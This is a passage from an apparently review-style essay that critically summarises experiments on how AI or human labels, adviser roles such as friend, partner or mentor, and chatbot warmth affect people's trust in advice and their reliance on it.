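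People who doubted doctors and preferred to manage their own health rated the AI nurse as more competent than other participants did. Landrum said this result was exploratory and needed repeating (Dolan, 2026, *People trust human nurses more than AI*).

The nurse's advantage conflicts less directly with Gallegos and colleagues' findings than it seems to. Landrum and colleagues measured how people judged advice given to someone else, while Gallegos and colleagues measured how far people's own views moved. Aydin and Malle had already found that people can approve of an AI less and still be persuaded by it just as much. The nurse also had a licence, a credential that neither AI could match.

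### Labels on true and false claims

In a 2024 experiment in China, labelling social media posts as AI-generated lowered the credibility of accurate posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and raised the credibility of false ones. A label that lowers credibility might still be useful, but only if it affects false claims more than true ones. The 433 participants rated eight posts about food safety and disease prevention in the style of the platform Sina Weibo. GPT-4 wrote all eight, four from accurate information and four from rumours that a science fact-checking site had debunked. Each post appeared at random with or without a red notice that it had been detected as AI-generated.

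The researchers suggest that people think of machines as objective, which makes a false claim that sounds factual more believable, but also as cold and poor at explaining, which makes a true one less believable. A simpler possibility is that the notice just made readers less sure of their judgement, which would move their ratings towards the middle of the scale. The researchers had chosen accurate posts that scored above 3.5 in a pretest and false ones that scored between 1.5 and 2.5, so this shift would lower ratings of the accurate posts and raise ratings of the false ones, as the study found. On either explanation, readers were worse at telling true posts from false ones when they saw the notice.

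The finding rests on only eight posts about two subjects, so it needs repeating elsewhere. Li and Yang (2024) found part of the same pattern, as AI labels made misinformation seem slightly more accurate. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025), an experiment with 1,500 people, tested accurate material and found that announcing AI authorship at the start of a public health message made readers trust it less and retain 17% less of it. Hovland and Weiss's students, by contrast, had learned almost as much from sources they distrusted as from those they trusted. But readers who discovered afterwards that the AI's role had been hidden thought much less of the organisation behind the message.

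A human label can also make people worse at judging logic. For *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories, half of which contained a fallacy such as "people have always done it this way". On a five-point scale, the fallacious comments scored 2.40 with no label, 2.53 with an AI label and 3.35 with a human label. Sound comments scored about the same under every label. People who saw a human label, or one naming a human with AI assistance, also finished about three minutes sooner than the others, which suggests they checked less.

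Here the AI label made almost no difference compared with no label, while the human label made a noticeable one. The averages in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment fall in the same order, though the gaps may be due to chance. When an experiment compares only "AI" with "human", a boost from the human label can look like a penalty from the AI label. But the AI notices in China and in *The disclosure dilemma* did lower the credibility of accurate text compared with no notice.

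### Conversations in which a human label won

*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) reports the result that is hardest to reconcile with Boissin and colleagues. The researchers recruited people with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine and had Claude Sonnet 4 argue with them about a conspiracy theory over three rounds. The final sample was 554, including a control group that chatted about the fire department. Confidence in the theory fell by 7.1 points when participants thought they were talking to an AI and by about 12.9 when they thought they were talking to a person. The supposed person was a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training, not a medical expert.

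Ballot and colleagues found that the AI label was less persuasive than the human expert label, although they had predicted the opposite because people might feel less judged by a machine. Participants saw the AI as less neutral and more threatening to their freedom to decide, and the difference in perceived neutrality statistically accounted for much of the gap in persuasion.

The researchers may have inflated that gap by removing 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, while doing no such screening in the AI group. If suspicious people are also harder to persuade, removing them left the human-label group easier to persuade on average. The removed participants had similar starting beliefs to those who stayed, but nobody can know how they would have responded if they had believed their partner was human.

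*Artificial Influence?* also found an advantage for human expertise. In it, 1,690 Americans discussed a false or unsupported belief with ChatGPT, thinking they were talking to ChatGPT, an expert, or another survey participant who disagreed with them. The expert label reduced certainty significantly more than the fellow-participant label did, but the ChatGPT label did not reduce it significantly more than the fellow-participant label. This does not establish that the expert label worked better than the ChatGPT label, since one difference can be significant and another not, even when they are nearly the same size.

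### When should a label matter?

The elaboration likelihood model could explain the split. If people rely on who is speaking when they can't or won't weigh the arguments, the label should matter little when a message gives reasons they can check, and more when they have to take it on trust.

Several results fit the idea that a label matters less when people can judge the argument itself. The messages in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment were full of statistics, and Boissin and colleagues' chatbot responded to the evidence each person gave. Ji et al. (2026) found that an "AI-written" label made health corrections seem less persuasive, but the effect was smaller when the quality of the argument was made prominent. In *AI Claims Authority*, Chen, Dai and Mou (2026) found that AI lost credibility when it corrected misinformation by appealing to authority instead of evidence. Pictures offer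 no argument to check, and *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports that labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the claims the images implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in two experiments. Images are a doubtful test, however, because knowing that a machine made a picture is direct evidence that the scene may never have happened, while a sentence written by a machine can still be true.

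Even the policy messages don't fit neatly. One of them put the fair market value of an average college football player at $178,000 a year, which participants were unlikely to verify during a survey, but it credited the figure to Drexel University and a players' association. The label may have made little difference because the text already cited human experts.

Other results go against the explanation. In Nahar and colleagues' study, the human label raised the ratings of fallacious comments by almost a full point, even though spotting a fallacy takes no outside knowledge. In Landrum and colleagues' experiment, the nurse's advantage was about the same for surprising medical advice as for expected advice, although people should rely more on the source when advice conflicts with their own sense of what is right. Ballot and colleagues found a larger label effect among vaccine sceptics, who presumably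 care more about vaccines than most people do about college athletes and so should have paid more attention to the arguments and less to the label. The researchers suggest that people who care about a subject use the source as one more piece of evidence, and that attitudes to chatbots may have become more negative since Boissin and colleagues collected their data.

People can judge advice by its label instead of its arguments, but a label can also change how they treat the arguments. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT was biased against their own political party. The strongest warning cut persuasion by 28%, and the people who read it wrote more and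 argued back more, engaging with the message in order to resist it. Nahar and colleagues' participants, by contrast, apparently relaxed their scrutiny when they saw a human name.

Petty and Cacioppo's model can accommodate both reactions because it allows a source to affect how much people think and which way their thinking leans. It can therefore fit nearly all these results, but it predicts few of them in advance. How easily people can check a message is a reasonable first guide to whether a label will matter. Their suspicions about the adviser's motives seem to matter at least as much, and they can infer little about those motives from the label "AI" alone.

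### The human in the label is a stranger

The human advisers in these experiments are strangers to the participants. Gallegos and colleagues' participants chose a "policy expert" by picking a number from 1 to 10. Nurse Dobson had a surname and a licence, and Ballot and colleagues' journalist had a backstory. Such a label can suggest expertise and perhaps neutrality, and a human label may also affect how close people feel to the adviser, but it can't give the participant and the adviser a history together.

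The student with two job offers has more to go on than the labels "AI" and "human expert". After three years, the student has seen the lecturer be right and wrong, and has some idea of whether the lecturer wishes them well. The lecturer's name could therefore influence the student far more than a stranger's title, or less if the lecturer has given poor advice before. A student who has used the same chatbot throughout the degree can also judge it by its record.

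## What changes when the adviser is a partner, a friend or a mentor?

Experimenters can't give strangers a shared history during a short experiment, but they can recruit people who already share one with someone else. Erik Hermann of the European University Viadrina and Max Alberhasky of California State University Long Beach recruited people in romantic relationships. Other researchers have given chatbots the role of a friend, a colleague or a servant, and a few have compared chatbots with university mentors.

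### Financial advice from a partner

Hermann and Alberhasky ran four online experiments, which Dolan (2026) describes in *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted as a romantic partner*. Participants imagined inheriting $10,000 and chose between a riskier fund with higher potential returns and a safer one with lower average returns. An adviser then recommended the fund they hadn't chosen, and they rated how likely they were to switch. The adviser was their partner, a robo-adviser (a program that recommends investments automatically), or a variation on one of these.

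| Participants | Advisers | Whose advice people were more willing to follow |
|---|---|---|
| 301 | Partner; robo-adviser | Partner |
| 298 | Partner; robo-adviser; robo-adviser named "Alex" | Partner and "Alex" about equally, both ahead of the unnamed robo-adviser |
| 445 | Partner; AI; partner who had used AI | Partner with or without AI about equally, both ahead of AI alone |
| 376 | The same three, with real funds from the company Fidelity | The same result |

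The researchers also measured two kinds of trust. Cognitive trust is believing that an adviser is skilled and reliable. Affective trust is feeling secure with the adviser and believing that it cares about you. Both helped explain the partner's advantage, but affective trust predicted people's choices much better.

The most likely reason is that the scenario gave participants no reason to think their partner knew more about funds than the software did, so the partner's advantage came much more from care than from competence. The decision may also have felt emotional, since couples often share money, and White's 2005 study had found that benevolence matters more in emotionally difficult decisions. But the result also affects the partner, and ignoring a partner's advice can start an argument. Participants who said they would switch may have done so partly to avoid one, and a rating of how likely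 they were to follow the advice can't separate that motive from trust.

Affective trust doesn't always matter most. When Yazan and colleagues asked people to vote on a fictional city's flood budget, trust in the chatbot's competence was the only kind that predicted reliance. The decision didn't involve participants' own partners or savings.

The partner's advantage also seems to conflict with Musso and Kappes's experiments, in which people adjusted real investments about as much for an AI as for a human. Closeness could explain the difference, since those human advisers were not the participants' partners. The money could also explain it, because it was real in Musso and Kappes's experiments and imaginary in Hermann and Alberhasky's. Hermann told Dolan that people might be more or less willing to follow advice when the consequences are real. We would need an experiment in which couples advise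 each other about money they can lose to tell which explanation is right.

The strangest of the four results is that naming the robo-adviser "Alex" made it about as influential as a partner, even though a name reveals nothing about a program's skill or motives. Hermann and Alberhasky attribute this to affective trust, which the name increased. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) similarly argues that human-like cues can lead people to credit a system with more goodwill and competence than it has, and that this can distort their sense of risk in finance and healthcare.

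However, the researchers tested "Alex" in only one experiment, with roughly a hundred people per group if the groups were equal in size, so the experiment could have missed a real difference. If a name really can affect the ratings as much as years of living together, the ratings probably reflect a first impression of the adviser more than the depth of a relationship.

The case of the partner who had used AI may matter more in practice. People didn't rate their partner lower for using it, so an AI's advice can gain credibility from the trusted person who passes it on. If the lecturer had asked a chatbot which job to recommend and passed on its answer, the student might have given it as much weight as the lecturer's own opinion.

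### Health advice from a friend, a colleague or a government department

A chatbot can also take on a role, and people expect different things from different roles. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) imagine a lonely user who confides in a chatbot and is told that it can't discuss personal matters. That reply would seem reasonable from a mathematics tutor but would seem like a fault in a mental health app. They argue that people apply the social scripts of human relationships to AI, and that the type of relationship affects which ones they use.

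In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026) tested how much an adviser's role changes reliance on the same health advice. The participants were 61 Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs) in rural Rajasthan, who had about 15 years' experience on average and had never used a chatbot built on a large language model. India has nearly a million ASHAs, women who support mothers and newborns in their own communities, often with limited training and little supervision.

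The researchers made mock WhatsApp screens for four chatbots that gave the same information in different ways:

- **Info-Bot** stated the answer plainly.
- **ASHA-Bot** reported what most ASHAs nearby did, for example that 84% of them gave a vaccine at birth.
- **ASHA-Friend-Bot** told the story of one fellow worker, such as "Radhika, an ASHA in your area".
- **Health-Dept-Bot** cited official guidelines and displayed the health department's emblem.

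The workers first compared the chatbots in pairs and picked the one they preferred. ASHA-Friend-Bot won 53 of its 61 comparisons, ASHA-Bot 36, Info-Bot 22 and Health-Dept-Bot 11.

Each worker then read four exchanges and said whether she would follow the advice. About half of the advice was wrong. Two of the questions were routine (low ambiguity), such as when to give the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis. The other two were harder (high ambiguity) because the official answer could clash with conditions in the village. In one, a mother wants to give birth in a health facility but her family objects. The training says to keep counselling the family, and the wrong answer was to stop.

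The table shows how often the workers said they would follow each chatbot. The counts in brackets are calculated from the percentages Wadhwa and colleagues report.

| Chatbot | Routine, right advice | Routine, wrong advice | Harder, right advice | Harder, wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASHA-Friend-Bot | 75.0% (9 of 12) | 90.0% (18 of 20) | 93.8% (15 of 16) | 100% (16 of 16) |
| ASHA-Bot | 86.7% (13 of 15) | 57.1% (8 of 14) | 71.4% (10 of 14) | 80.0% (12 of 15) |
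| Info-Bot | 81.8% (9 of 11) | 55.6% (10 of 18) | 85.7% (12 of 14) | 53.3% (8 of 15) |
| Health-Dept-Bot | 90.5% (19 of 21) | 9.1% (1 of 11) | 88.9% (16 of 18) | 7.1% (1 of 14) |

The researchers scored calibration as the share of right advice that workers followed minus the share of wrong advice that they followed. A score of 100 would mean following all the right advice and none of the wrong. Health-Dept-Bot had by far the best calibration, at 81.4 points on routine questions and 81.8 on harder ones. Info-Bot scored 26.3 and 32.4, and ASHA-Friend-Bot scored −15.0 and −6.2, so the workers showed no sign of telling its right answers from its wrong ones. A developer who picked the bot that the workers said they liked best would have chosen the most misleading of the four and rejected the safest.

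The workers accepted 34 of 36 wrong answers from ASHA-Friend-Bot and only 2 of 25 from Health-Dept-Bot. The groups are small, so the exact percentages are rough, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. These counts are more reliable here than the paper's significance tests, because the paper reports the same regression results for routine and harder questions, which suggests either a copying error or a single analysis of both.

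### Why the workers believed the friend

In interviews, workers said the friendly stories felt like a colleague's confirmation, so they agreed without thinking. When they didn't know the answer, they treated the story as evidence. In one exchange, ASHA-Friend-Bot advised that a child who misses the measles and rubella vaccine at nine months should not get it later. The worker had never heard of this rule, but the chatbot added that another ASHA at her health centre had given the same advice, and she assumed it was an update she had missed.

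The official style had the opposite effect. One worker said she already knew the right answer, but "when it came in that official style I slowed down and compared".

Wadhwa and colleagues therefore credit the formal tone with making people stop and think, but the content of the claims may also have mattered. If a chatbot claims that, under the department's guidelines, workers should stop counselling a reluctant family, a worker who has studied those guidelines can recognise the mistake. If it claims that a colleague stopped counselling, she can't show that this is false, and it may well be true of somebody. So the authority framing might protect only people who know what the authority recommends. A new worker who had never read the guidelines could accept wrong answers attributed to the department as readily as those attributed to a friend.

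The workers often ask each other first because the supervisor may be several kilometres away and colleagues know what local families will accept. Some also feared their supervisors. When one worker admitted to entering 1,000 vaccine vials instead of 100, her supervisor scolded her in front of 15 colleagues, and she stopped asking about her mistakes. The graduate students in Pal and colleagues' study avoided their instructors for a similar reason.

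Wadhwa and colleagues argue that trusting colleagues is usually a good rule but becomes dangerous when a program imitates a colleague without being accountable like one. The real Radhika, for example, would have to face her neighbours after giving bad advice. Earp and colleagues add that a relationship with an AI is "layered", because the company that provides the AI also shapes what it says. A user may expect loyalty from a chatbot that acts like a friend, but the company behind it has other interests.

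The researchers suggest two remedies, but didn't test either. A chatbot could switch from stories to official guidelines when a worker is about to act, for example by giving a dose, or it could combine a colleague's story with the guideline that supports it. The combined version might be worse if the chatbot gets the guideline wrong, since the story would make the mistake more believable.

The study has other limits. The workers judged single exchanges on a static screen and only said what they would do. All four advisers were chatbots, so the results can't show whether a real colleague's wrong advice would have been received better or worse than ASHA-Friend-Bot's.

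### A chatbot that calls you "friend" or "master"

ASHA-Friend-Bot's influence may have come as much from its stories about real-sounding colleagues as from its friendliness. *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment at Shanghai Jiao Tong University with a chatbot called Tobi that told no such stories. In the experiment, 132 students played seven rounds of an investment game in which Tobi advised them on digital art. In each round they decided how many of 100 virtual coins to entrust to Tobi, then rated their trust in it from 0 to 10.

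Tobi spoke casually to half the students and called them "friend", and spoke formally to the rest and called them "master". A research assistant in a nearby room typed Tobi's messages from a script, and the researchers arranged for the investments to fail in the fourth and sixth rounds.

| | Friend-like Tobi | Servant-like Tobi |
|---|---|---|
| Coins invested, round 1 | 76.0 | 65.7 |
| Coins invested, round 2 | 82.4 | 69.2 |
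| Trust rating, round 1 (0 to 10) | 7.25 | 7.55 |
| Trust rating, round 2 (0 to 10) | 7.76 | 7.87 |
| Fall in trust rating after the first loss | 1.53 | 2.58 |

The students' use of their coins showed that they relied more on the friend from the start, but they didn't say they trusted it more. Trust ratings for the first two rounds did not differ significantly between the roles, nor did answers to a longer questionnaire at the end about Tobi's honesty and competence. This is hard to reconcile with Hermann and Alberhasky's account, in which an adviser gains influence because people feel that it cares.

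Ratings fell further for the servant than for the friend, although the researchers had expected a friend's failure to hurt more, as a betrayal would. They conclude that friendship with an AI softens the impact of failures and helps trust recover, but the data support only part of this. After the first loss, the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they cut their investments, and neither group's trust recovered faster.

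It is also unclear whether the friendly role increased investment or the servile one reduced it, because no group used Tobi without a role. Some students may have disliked hearing "master" from a machine. Because the researchers had fixed the wins and losses in advance, the extra coins did not indicate good or bad judgement. The experiment shows that a role alone can affect reliance, but unlike the study of the ASHAs, it did not measure calibration.

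### What mentors provide

A mentor offers more than warmth or expertise. The National Academies' *The Science of Effective Mentorship in STEMM* (2019), on mentoring in science, technology, engineering, mathematics and medicine, defines mentorship as a working alliance in which people help each other grow over time through career and psychosocial (personal and emotional) support.

That division goes back to the management researcher Kram. According to *Microaggressions and Coping with Linkages for Mentoring*, career support includes sponsorship, protection, coaching and introducing the mentee to influential people, and psychosocial support includes acting as a role model, accepting the mentee, counselling and friendship.

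Much of what mentors do for their mentees isn't advice. *A Model for Strengthening Mentors* lists Kram's mentor roles, which include using influence in an organisation for the mentee's benefit. *Minoritized students and their faculty research mentors view benevolence differently* asked 11 students how their mentors showed that they cared, and eight emphasised practical support. One student described a busy mentor who still wrote reference letters when asked and emailed the undergraduates about opportunities.

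If students followed mentors' advice more than chatbots', that alone wouldn't show that they thought mentors had better judgement. A lecturer who recommends an engineering firm may also write the student's reference, know people who work there and ask next month how the job is going. The student might take the advice to keep the lecturer's support, or because the lecturer can help them succeed at the firm. A chatbot can make the same recommendation, but it can't vouch for the student or introduce them to people who work there.

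Some mentors neglect their students, take credit for their work or lack the necessary expertise, according to a National Academies report. Many students have no mentor. In a 2018 Gallup survey cited in the report, only 22% of undergraduates in science and engineering strongly agreed that they had one. For the others, the alternative to a chatbot's advice may be a search engine or a friend who knows no more than they do.

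### Replies from professors and from ChatGPT

Researchers at Clark University came closest to comparing an AI with human mentors. For *ChatGPT or Human Mentors?* (2025), they asked faculty members with awards or other recognition for mentoring to answer three emails from students. One student felt they didn't belong at college, one had done badly in a midterm, and one was struggling with their mental health. ChatGPT-3.5 answered the same emails. The researchers collected nine human and nine AI replies and formatted them as Gmail messages.

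Undergraduates read three randomly chosen replies to each email without being told who had written them. They guessed whether each reply came from a person or an AI, then rated it from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, caring and how likely they would be to contact the sender again. The paper reports 127 participants in its abstract but 147 in its methods section.

Lee and Esposito (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI as a Mentor Resource*, analysed the same data further and report these average ratings for caring:

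| Problem | Believed AI | Believed human | Really AI | Really human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not belonging | 2.67 | 4.00 | 2.91 | 3.74 |
| Poor exam result | 2.73 | 3.56 | 3.06 | 3.25 |
| Mental health | 2.93 | 3.77 | 3.54 | 3.33 |

Students always gave higher scores to replies they believed a person had written. Who had actually written the reply mattered much less, except in the case of the student who felt they didn't belong, where the professors' replies scored clearly higher. On mental health, ChatGPT's replies scored slightly higher for caring than the professors' did, and students recognised them as AI only 57% of the time, little better than guessing. For the exam problem, who students believed had written the reply and how useful they considered ChatGPT together accounted for 12% of the variation in their willingness to write again. When the actual source was used instead of the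 believed one, the figure was about 1%.

*ChatGPT or Human Mentors?* concludes that students' judgements depend on their perceptions rather than the quality of the content. The study's design doesn't fully support this conclusion, because the students guessed the source themselves instead of seeing a randomly assigned label. A student might find a reply cold, guess for that reason that an AI wrote it, and then rate it low.

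Lee and Esposito's results suggest that students inferred the author from the quality of the reply. One student thought a professor's reply was written by AI because it was "too formal and robotic". In the mental health case, each extra point for helpfulness lowered the odds of identifying the author correctly by about a fifth, partly because students mistook warm AI replies for human ones. However, these ratings explained very little of students' accuracy overall.

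*ChatGPT or Human Mentors?* also asked students about their own experience of being mentored. Those who rated that experience more highly were less willing to write again to a sender they believed was an AI. The correlation was weak (−0.11), accounting for about 1% of the variation. Students whose main mentor was a faculty member weren't significantly better at telling whether a person or an AI had written a reply.

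The professors were experienced mentors, but to most readers they were anonymous and had written a single email. The experiment compares how mentors and ChatGPT write to a student they don't know, so it doesn't test advice given within a continuing relationship. It also measures ratings and intentions, not whether people relied on the advice. The model used, ChatGPT-3.5, is far behind current models, which might write more convincing replies.

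### Do people want a coach or a friend?

People who use a chatbot for personal advice can often choose its role. Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Gives Advice*, asked 148 undergraduates at a North American university to imagine messaging a chatbot about a personal problem. The students chose the most important qualities for a "coach" or "counsellor" and for a "friend" or "companion". They then ranked these two roles against an ordinary chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

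Students wanted goal-focused guidance, professionalism and reliability from the coach, and warmth, humour and help with understanding their emotions from the friend. They valued good listening in both. But at every level of trust in AI, only a minority chose the coach. Students who trusted AI more leaned towards the friend, while those who trusted it less leaned towards the ordinary chatbot. Interest in the friend also rose with well-being, so the students who wanted a companion weren't mainly the unhappy ones.

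If the ASHA results apply to students, the people most inclined to trust AI would also choose the role that makes its mistakes hardest to notice. This is speculative, since a survey about imaginary chatbots can't show what students would do with the advice. In another part of their research, Kumar and colleagues asked 161 teachers, therapists, coaches and human resources staff to judge replies to people who wanted more self-discipline. Without seeing the sources, these experienced advisers ranked advice from GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the most popular replies on Reddit. Kumar and colleagues describe the AI's strength as structured, coach-like guidance, but the fewest students chose that role.

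### The missing mentor experiment

A search found no experiments that label an AI a mentor, coach or teacher and then measure whether people act on its advice, although some may exist. The nearest work is in education. *Investigating Students' Preferences for AI Roles in Mathematical Modelling* (2025) cites earlier research in which an AI in a teacher's role produced better learning than one with no role. Learners also felt more pressure from an AI teacher, and found an AI that played a fellow student more enjoyable. Better learning doesn't show that students will rely on the AI's advice, because a student can learn calculus from an AI tutor and still ignore its opinion about which job to take.

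None of the studies above compares advice from a person's own mentor with advice from an AI, either. Most claims about how their influence would differ are therefore inferences from a mentor's separate qualities. The evidence about expertise comes from nurses and physicists whom participants didn't know, the evidence about goodwill comes partly from generosity in a points game, and the evidence about lasting relationships comes from imagined advice from a romantic partner.

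It would be risky to estimate a mentor's influence by adding the effects of closeness and authority. In Rajasthan, a colleague's voice led workers to accept mistakes, while official authority helped them notice mistakes. A mentor has both closeness and authority, and nobody knows which would matter more when the mentor is wrong.

Researchers could test this directly by asking students' real mentors to write advice about a decision the students are facing, and having a chatbot write its own. They would show each text under either the mentor's name or the chatbot's, then record what the students decided. Comparing all four combinations would let them separate the influence of the mentor's name from the quality of the mentor's advice. The mentors would have to agree to put their names on the chatbot's advice, and students who know their mentors well might recognise that the mentors hadn't written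 it.

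## Does a warm or personal AI persuade more than a neutral one?

A mentor's warmth usually comes with years of acquaintance, but a developer can make a chatbot sound warm in an afternoon by rewriting its instructions. People often worry that a warm style makes users feel close to the chatbot, that closeness makes them trust it, and that trust makes them rely on its advice. In that case, the student with two job offers would be more likely to sign with the start-up if the chatbot had first praised the question and asked how they were feeling.

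Even if every link in this chain is real, the effect of warmth shrinks at each one. In a simple linear model, its effect on reliance through the chain is the product of the three links' effects. If each link has a standardised effect of 0.3 (one standard deviation more of the cause goes with 0.3 standard deviations more of the effect), the total is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, which most experiments are too small to detect. Evidence that warmth increases trust is therefore only weak evidence that it increases reliance, so researchers have to measure decisions as well. Warmth could also affect decisions without changing trust, for instance if people find it awkward to contradict a friendly speaker.

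### From a warm style to closeness

In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) instructed a chatbot, Google's Gemini 2.0, to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and, independently, minimal, medium or maximal competence. For a second group, they varied cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling). The 115 participants, whose average age was 21, each had 18 exchanges about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships, and rated each version of the chatbot on seven-point scales.

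The table shows how far the average ratings rose between the minimal and maximal versions.

| Quality that the researchers increased | Closeness | Trust | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Competence | 0.4 | 2.3 | no clear change |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Affective empathy | 0.3 | no clear change | 0.5 |

Warmth made people feel closer to the chatbot, but it affected trust much less than competence did. Most of the gain in closeness came between minimal and medium warmth. Commercial chatbots are already friendly, so making them friendlier may add little. Each participant also encountered nine versions in a row, which probably made the differences more noticeable than they would be to someone using a single chatbot.

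The topic of conversation also affected closeness. In the group whose chatbots varied in warmth and competence, people who discussed relationships or healthy living rated their closeness at 2.5 on average, compared with 1.7 for those who discussed biology or history. But they didn't trust the chatbot more, which doesn't fit well with the chain, in which trust should follow closeness.

People tend to grow closer when they confide in each other. Psychologists can speed this up with the "fast friends" procedure, in which two strangers take turns answering increasingly personal questions. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, ran a typed version with 492 students in Germany. Participants thought they were exchanging answers live, but their partner's answers were prewritten. Six real students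 wrote some of them, and Google's PaLM 2 model wrote the rest as six students it had invented at the researchers' request. Some participants answered small-talk questions, while others had "deep talk", such as describing their most treasured memory.

After about 15 minutes, participants rated how close they felt to their partner on a nine-picture version of the overlapping-circles scale. Among those who believed their partner was human, closeness after deep talk averaged 4.48 when the answers came from the AI and 3.85 when they came from real students. After small talk, closeness was higher with the students, 4.33 against 3.82, but that difference could be due to chance.

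The most likely reason is that the AI's answers revealed more personal information. They contained more words about the self, emotions and relationships, and participants felt closer to partners whose answers had more of these words. Real students may hold back with a stranger to protect their privacy, which an invented student has no need to do. But the partner's openness accounted for only about 6% of the variation in closeness, and the comparison rests on twelve sets of answers. The real students had also written their answers without seeing anything from the person who would read them, so they could not respond to that person.

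In the second part of the research, which used only deep talk, Kleinert and colleagues told some participants that their partner was an AI. Average closeness was 3.72 under the AI label and 4.17 under the human label, regardless of who had written the partner's answers. People who thought they were writing to an AI also wrote shorter answers, and people who wrote less felt less close, so lower effort may explain part of the difference. Closeness still grew by about one point over the conversation under the AI label, compared with 1.2 points under the human label.

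Kleinert and colleagues found that AI-written answers produced more closeness than human-written ones when the AI's answers were presented as human. Their averages imply that this lead almost disappeared under the AI label, but the test of whether the label changed its size was not significant. Their conclusion that the AI led only when disguised as human is therefore too strong. The results also show that an adviser that is open about being an AI can create some closeness, though less than the same words would under a human name.

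The researchers had also planned to test whether closeness leads to trust. After the conversation, participants played a trust game with their partner for real money, but 47.4% handed over the maximum. That left little variation to explain, so the researchers dropped the measure.

### Conversational style and false health advice

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether a conversational style, which includes a warm manner, makes people believe false information. They told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared set and received a false answer, written in a more conversational style for some participants than for others. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

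People rated the false information as more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar explain this by the "negative machine heuristic", a rule of thumb that machines are mechanical and can't judge subjective matters or detect emotions. People were less likely to think of this rule when the assistant was chatty. But a machine's ability to detect emotions has no bearing on whether ginger treats cancer. If the explanation is right, people judged a factual claim by the assistant's manner, which is close to what Petty and Cacioppo call the peripheral route.

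The experiment also tested a remedy. According to McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, participants saw one of four versions of the assistant:

- no way to check the answer
- a small icon warning that the information might be wrong
- a button that they could click to check the answer
- a button that they had to click before they could continue

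Nearly half of the participants checked the answer when checking was optional. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, not among those who only saw the warning icon. A standing notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is much more like the icon than the button, so it may not lower trust either.

The people who chose to click may already have been suspicious, so their lower trust could be a cause of clicking as well as a result. The compulsory button avoids this problem because people were assigned to it at random. But the experiment can't show whether checking improves calibration, because every answer was false and anything that lowered trust looked like an improvement. In ordinary use most answers may be right, and a tool that made people doubt everything would do harm. To test calibration, researchers would have to mix true and false answers and see whether people who check are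 better at telling them apart.

### An assistant that argued against experts

Liao and Sundar measured belief in a claim, and Kadambi and colleagues measured ratings. Yazan and colleagues' experiment on the fictional city that floods went further by including a decision. The chatbot, built on GPT-5.4, used the same prepared arguments with every participant to suggest that the experts had exaggerated the risks. It ended each answer by encouraging people to reconsider the budget, but it didn't openly disagree with the experts or tell anyone how to vote.

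The researchers varied whether the assistant was warm or neutral and whether it tailored its explanations to the participant. The warm versions opened with praise such as "Great question" and added emojis. The tailored versions explained points with analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies. Participants noticed both differences. They rated the warm versions at 5.41 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral ones at 4.49.

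| Assistant | Fall in confidence in the experts (points out of 100) | Approvers who switched to rejecting the budget | "Emotional trust" (1 to 7) | "Competent trust" (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, untailored | 11.5 | 60.3% | 4.60 | 5.09 |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 | 54.2% | 4.44 | 4.80 |
| Warm, untailored | 4.0 | 57.5% | 4.56 | 4.87 |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 | 56.4% | 4.47 | 4.79 |

The plain assistant was the most persuasive. After adjusting for differences between participants, adding warmth alone reduced its effect on confidence by 7.7 points, and adding tailoring alone reduced it by 7.6. Adding both reduced it by 3.6 points, which was not statistically significant. So warmth made the assistant less persuasive here only when it didn't tailor its answers. The estimate for warmth alone is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.1 to 14.3 points.

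The votes didn't follow the same pattern. With the groups combined, 57% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to a warm assistant, the same share as after talking to a neutral one. The figures were 55% for tailored assistants and 59% for untailored ones. With about 150 people on each side of these comparisons, a difference of ten percentage points could have gone undetected, but there is no sign of one in favour of warmth.

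Yazan and colleagues' study is weak evidence for their suggestion that people are more likely to defer to an AI assistant than to an expert. The assistant spoke last and answered questions, while the experts' only input was a written assessment that participants read at the start. The study also had no group that heard the same objections from a person, and none that simply voted twice. Any critic who spoke last might have changed as many votes.

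Neither warmth nor tailoring significantly changed either kind of trust. "Emotional trust" meant feeling secure, comfortable and content about relying on the assistant. "Competent trust", the kind that predicted reliance, meant believing that the assistant was honest and unbiased and had integrity, which is closer to honesty than to expertise.

Oddly, among people who thought the assistant equally honest, those with more emotional trust in it (who felt more comfortable relying on it) lost *less* confidence in the experts. Yazan and colleagues suggest that people who felt comfort without matching respect may have seen the assistant as warm but incompetent. The result may also be a statistical artefact. The two kinds of trust overlapped heavily, which can easily lead a model to give them opposite signs. The researchers also measured trust after the vote, so some people may have said they trusted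 the assistant because they had just followed it.

### Wrong answers in a warm tone

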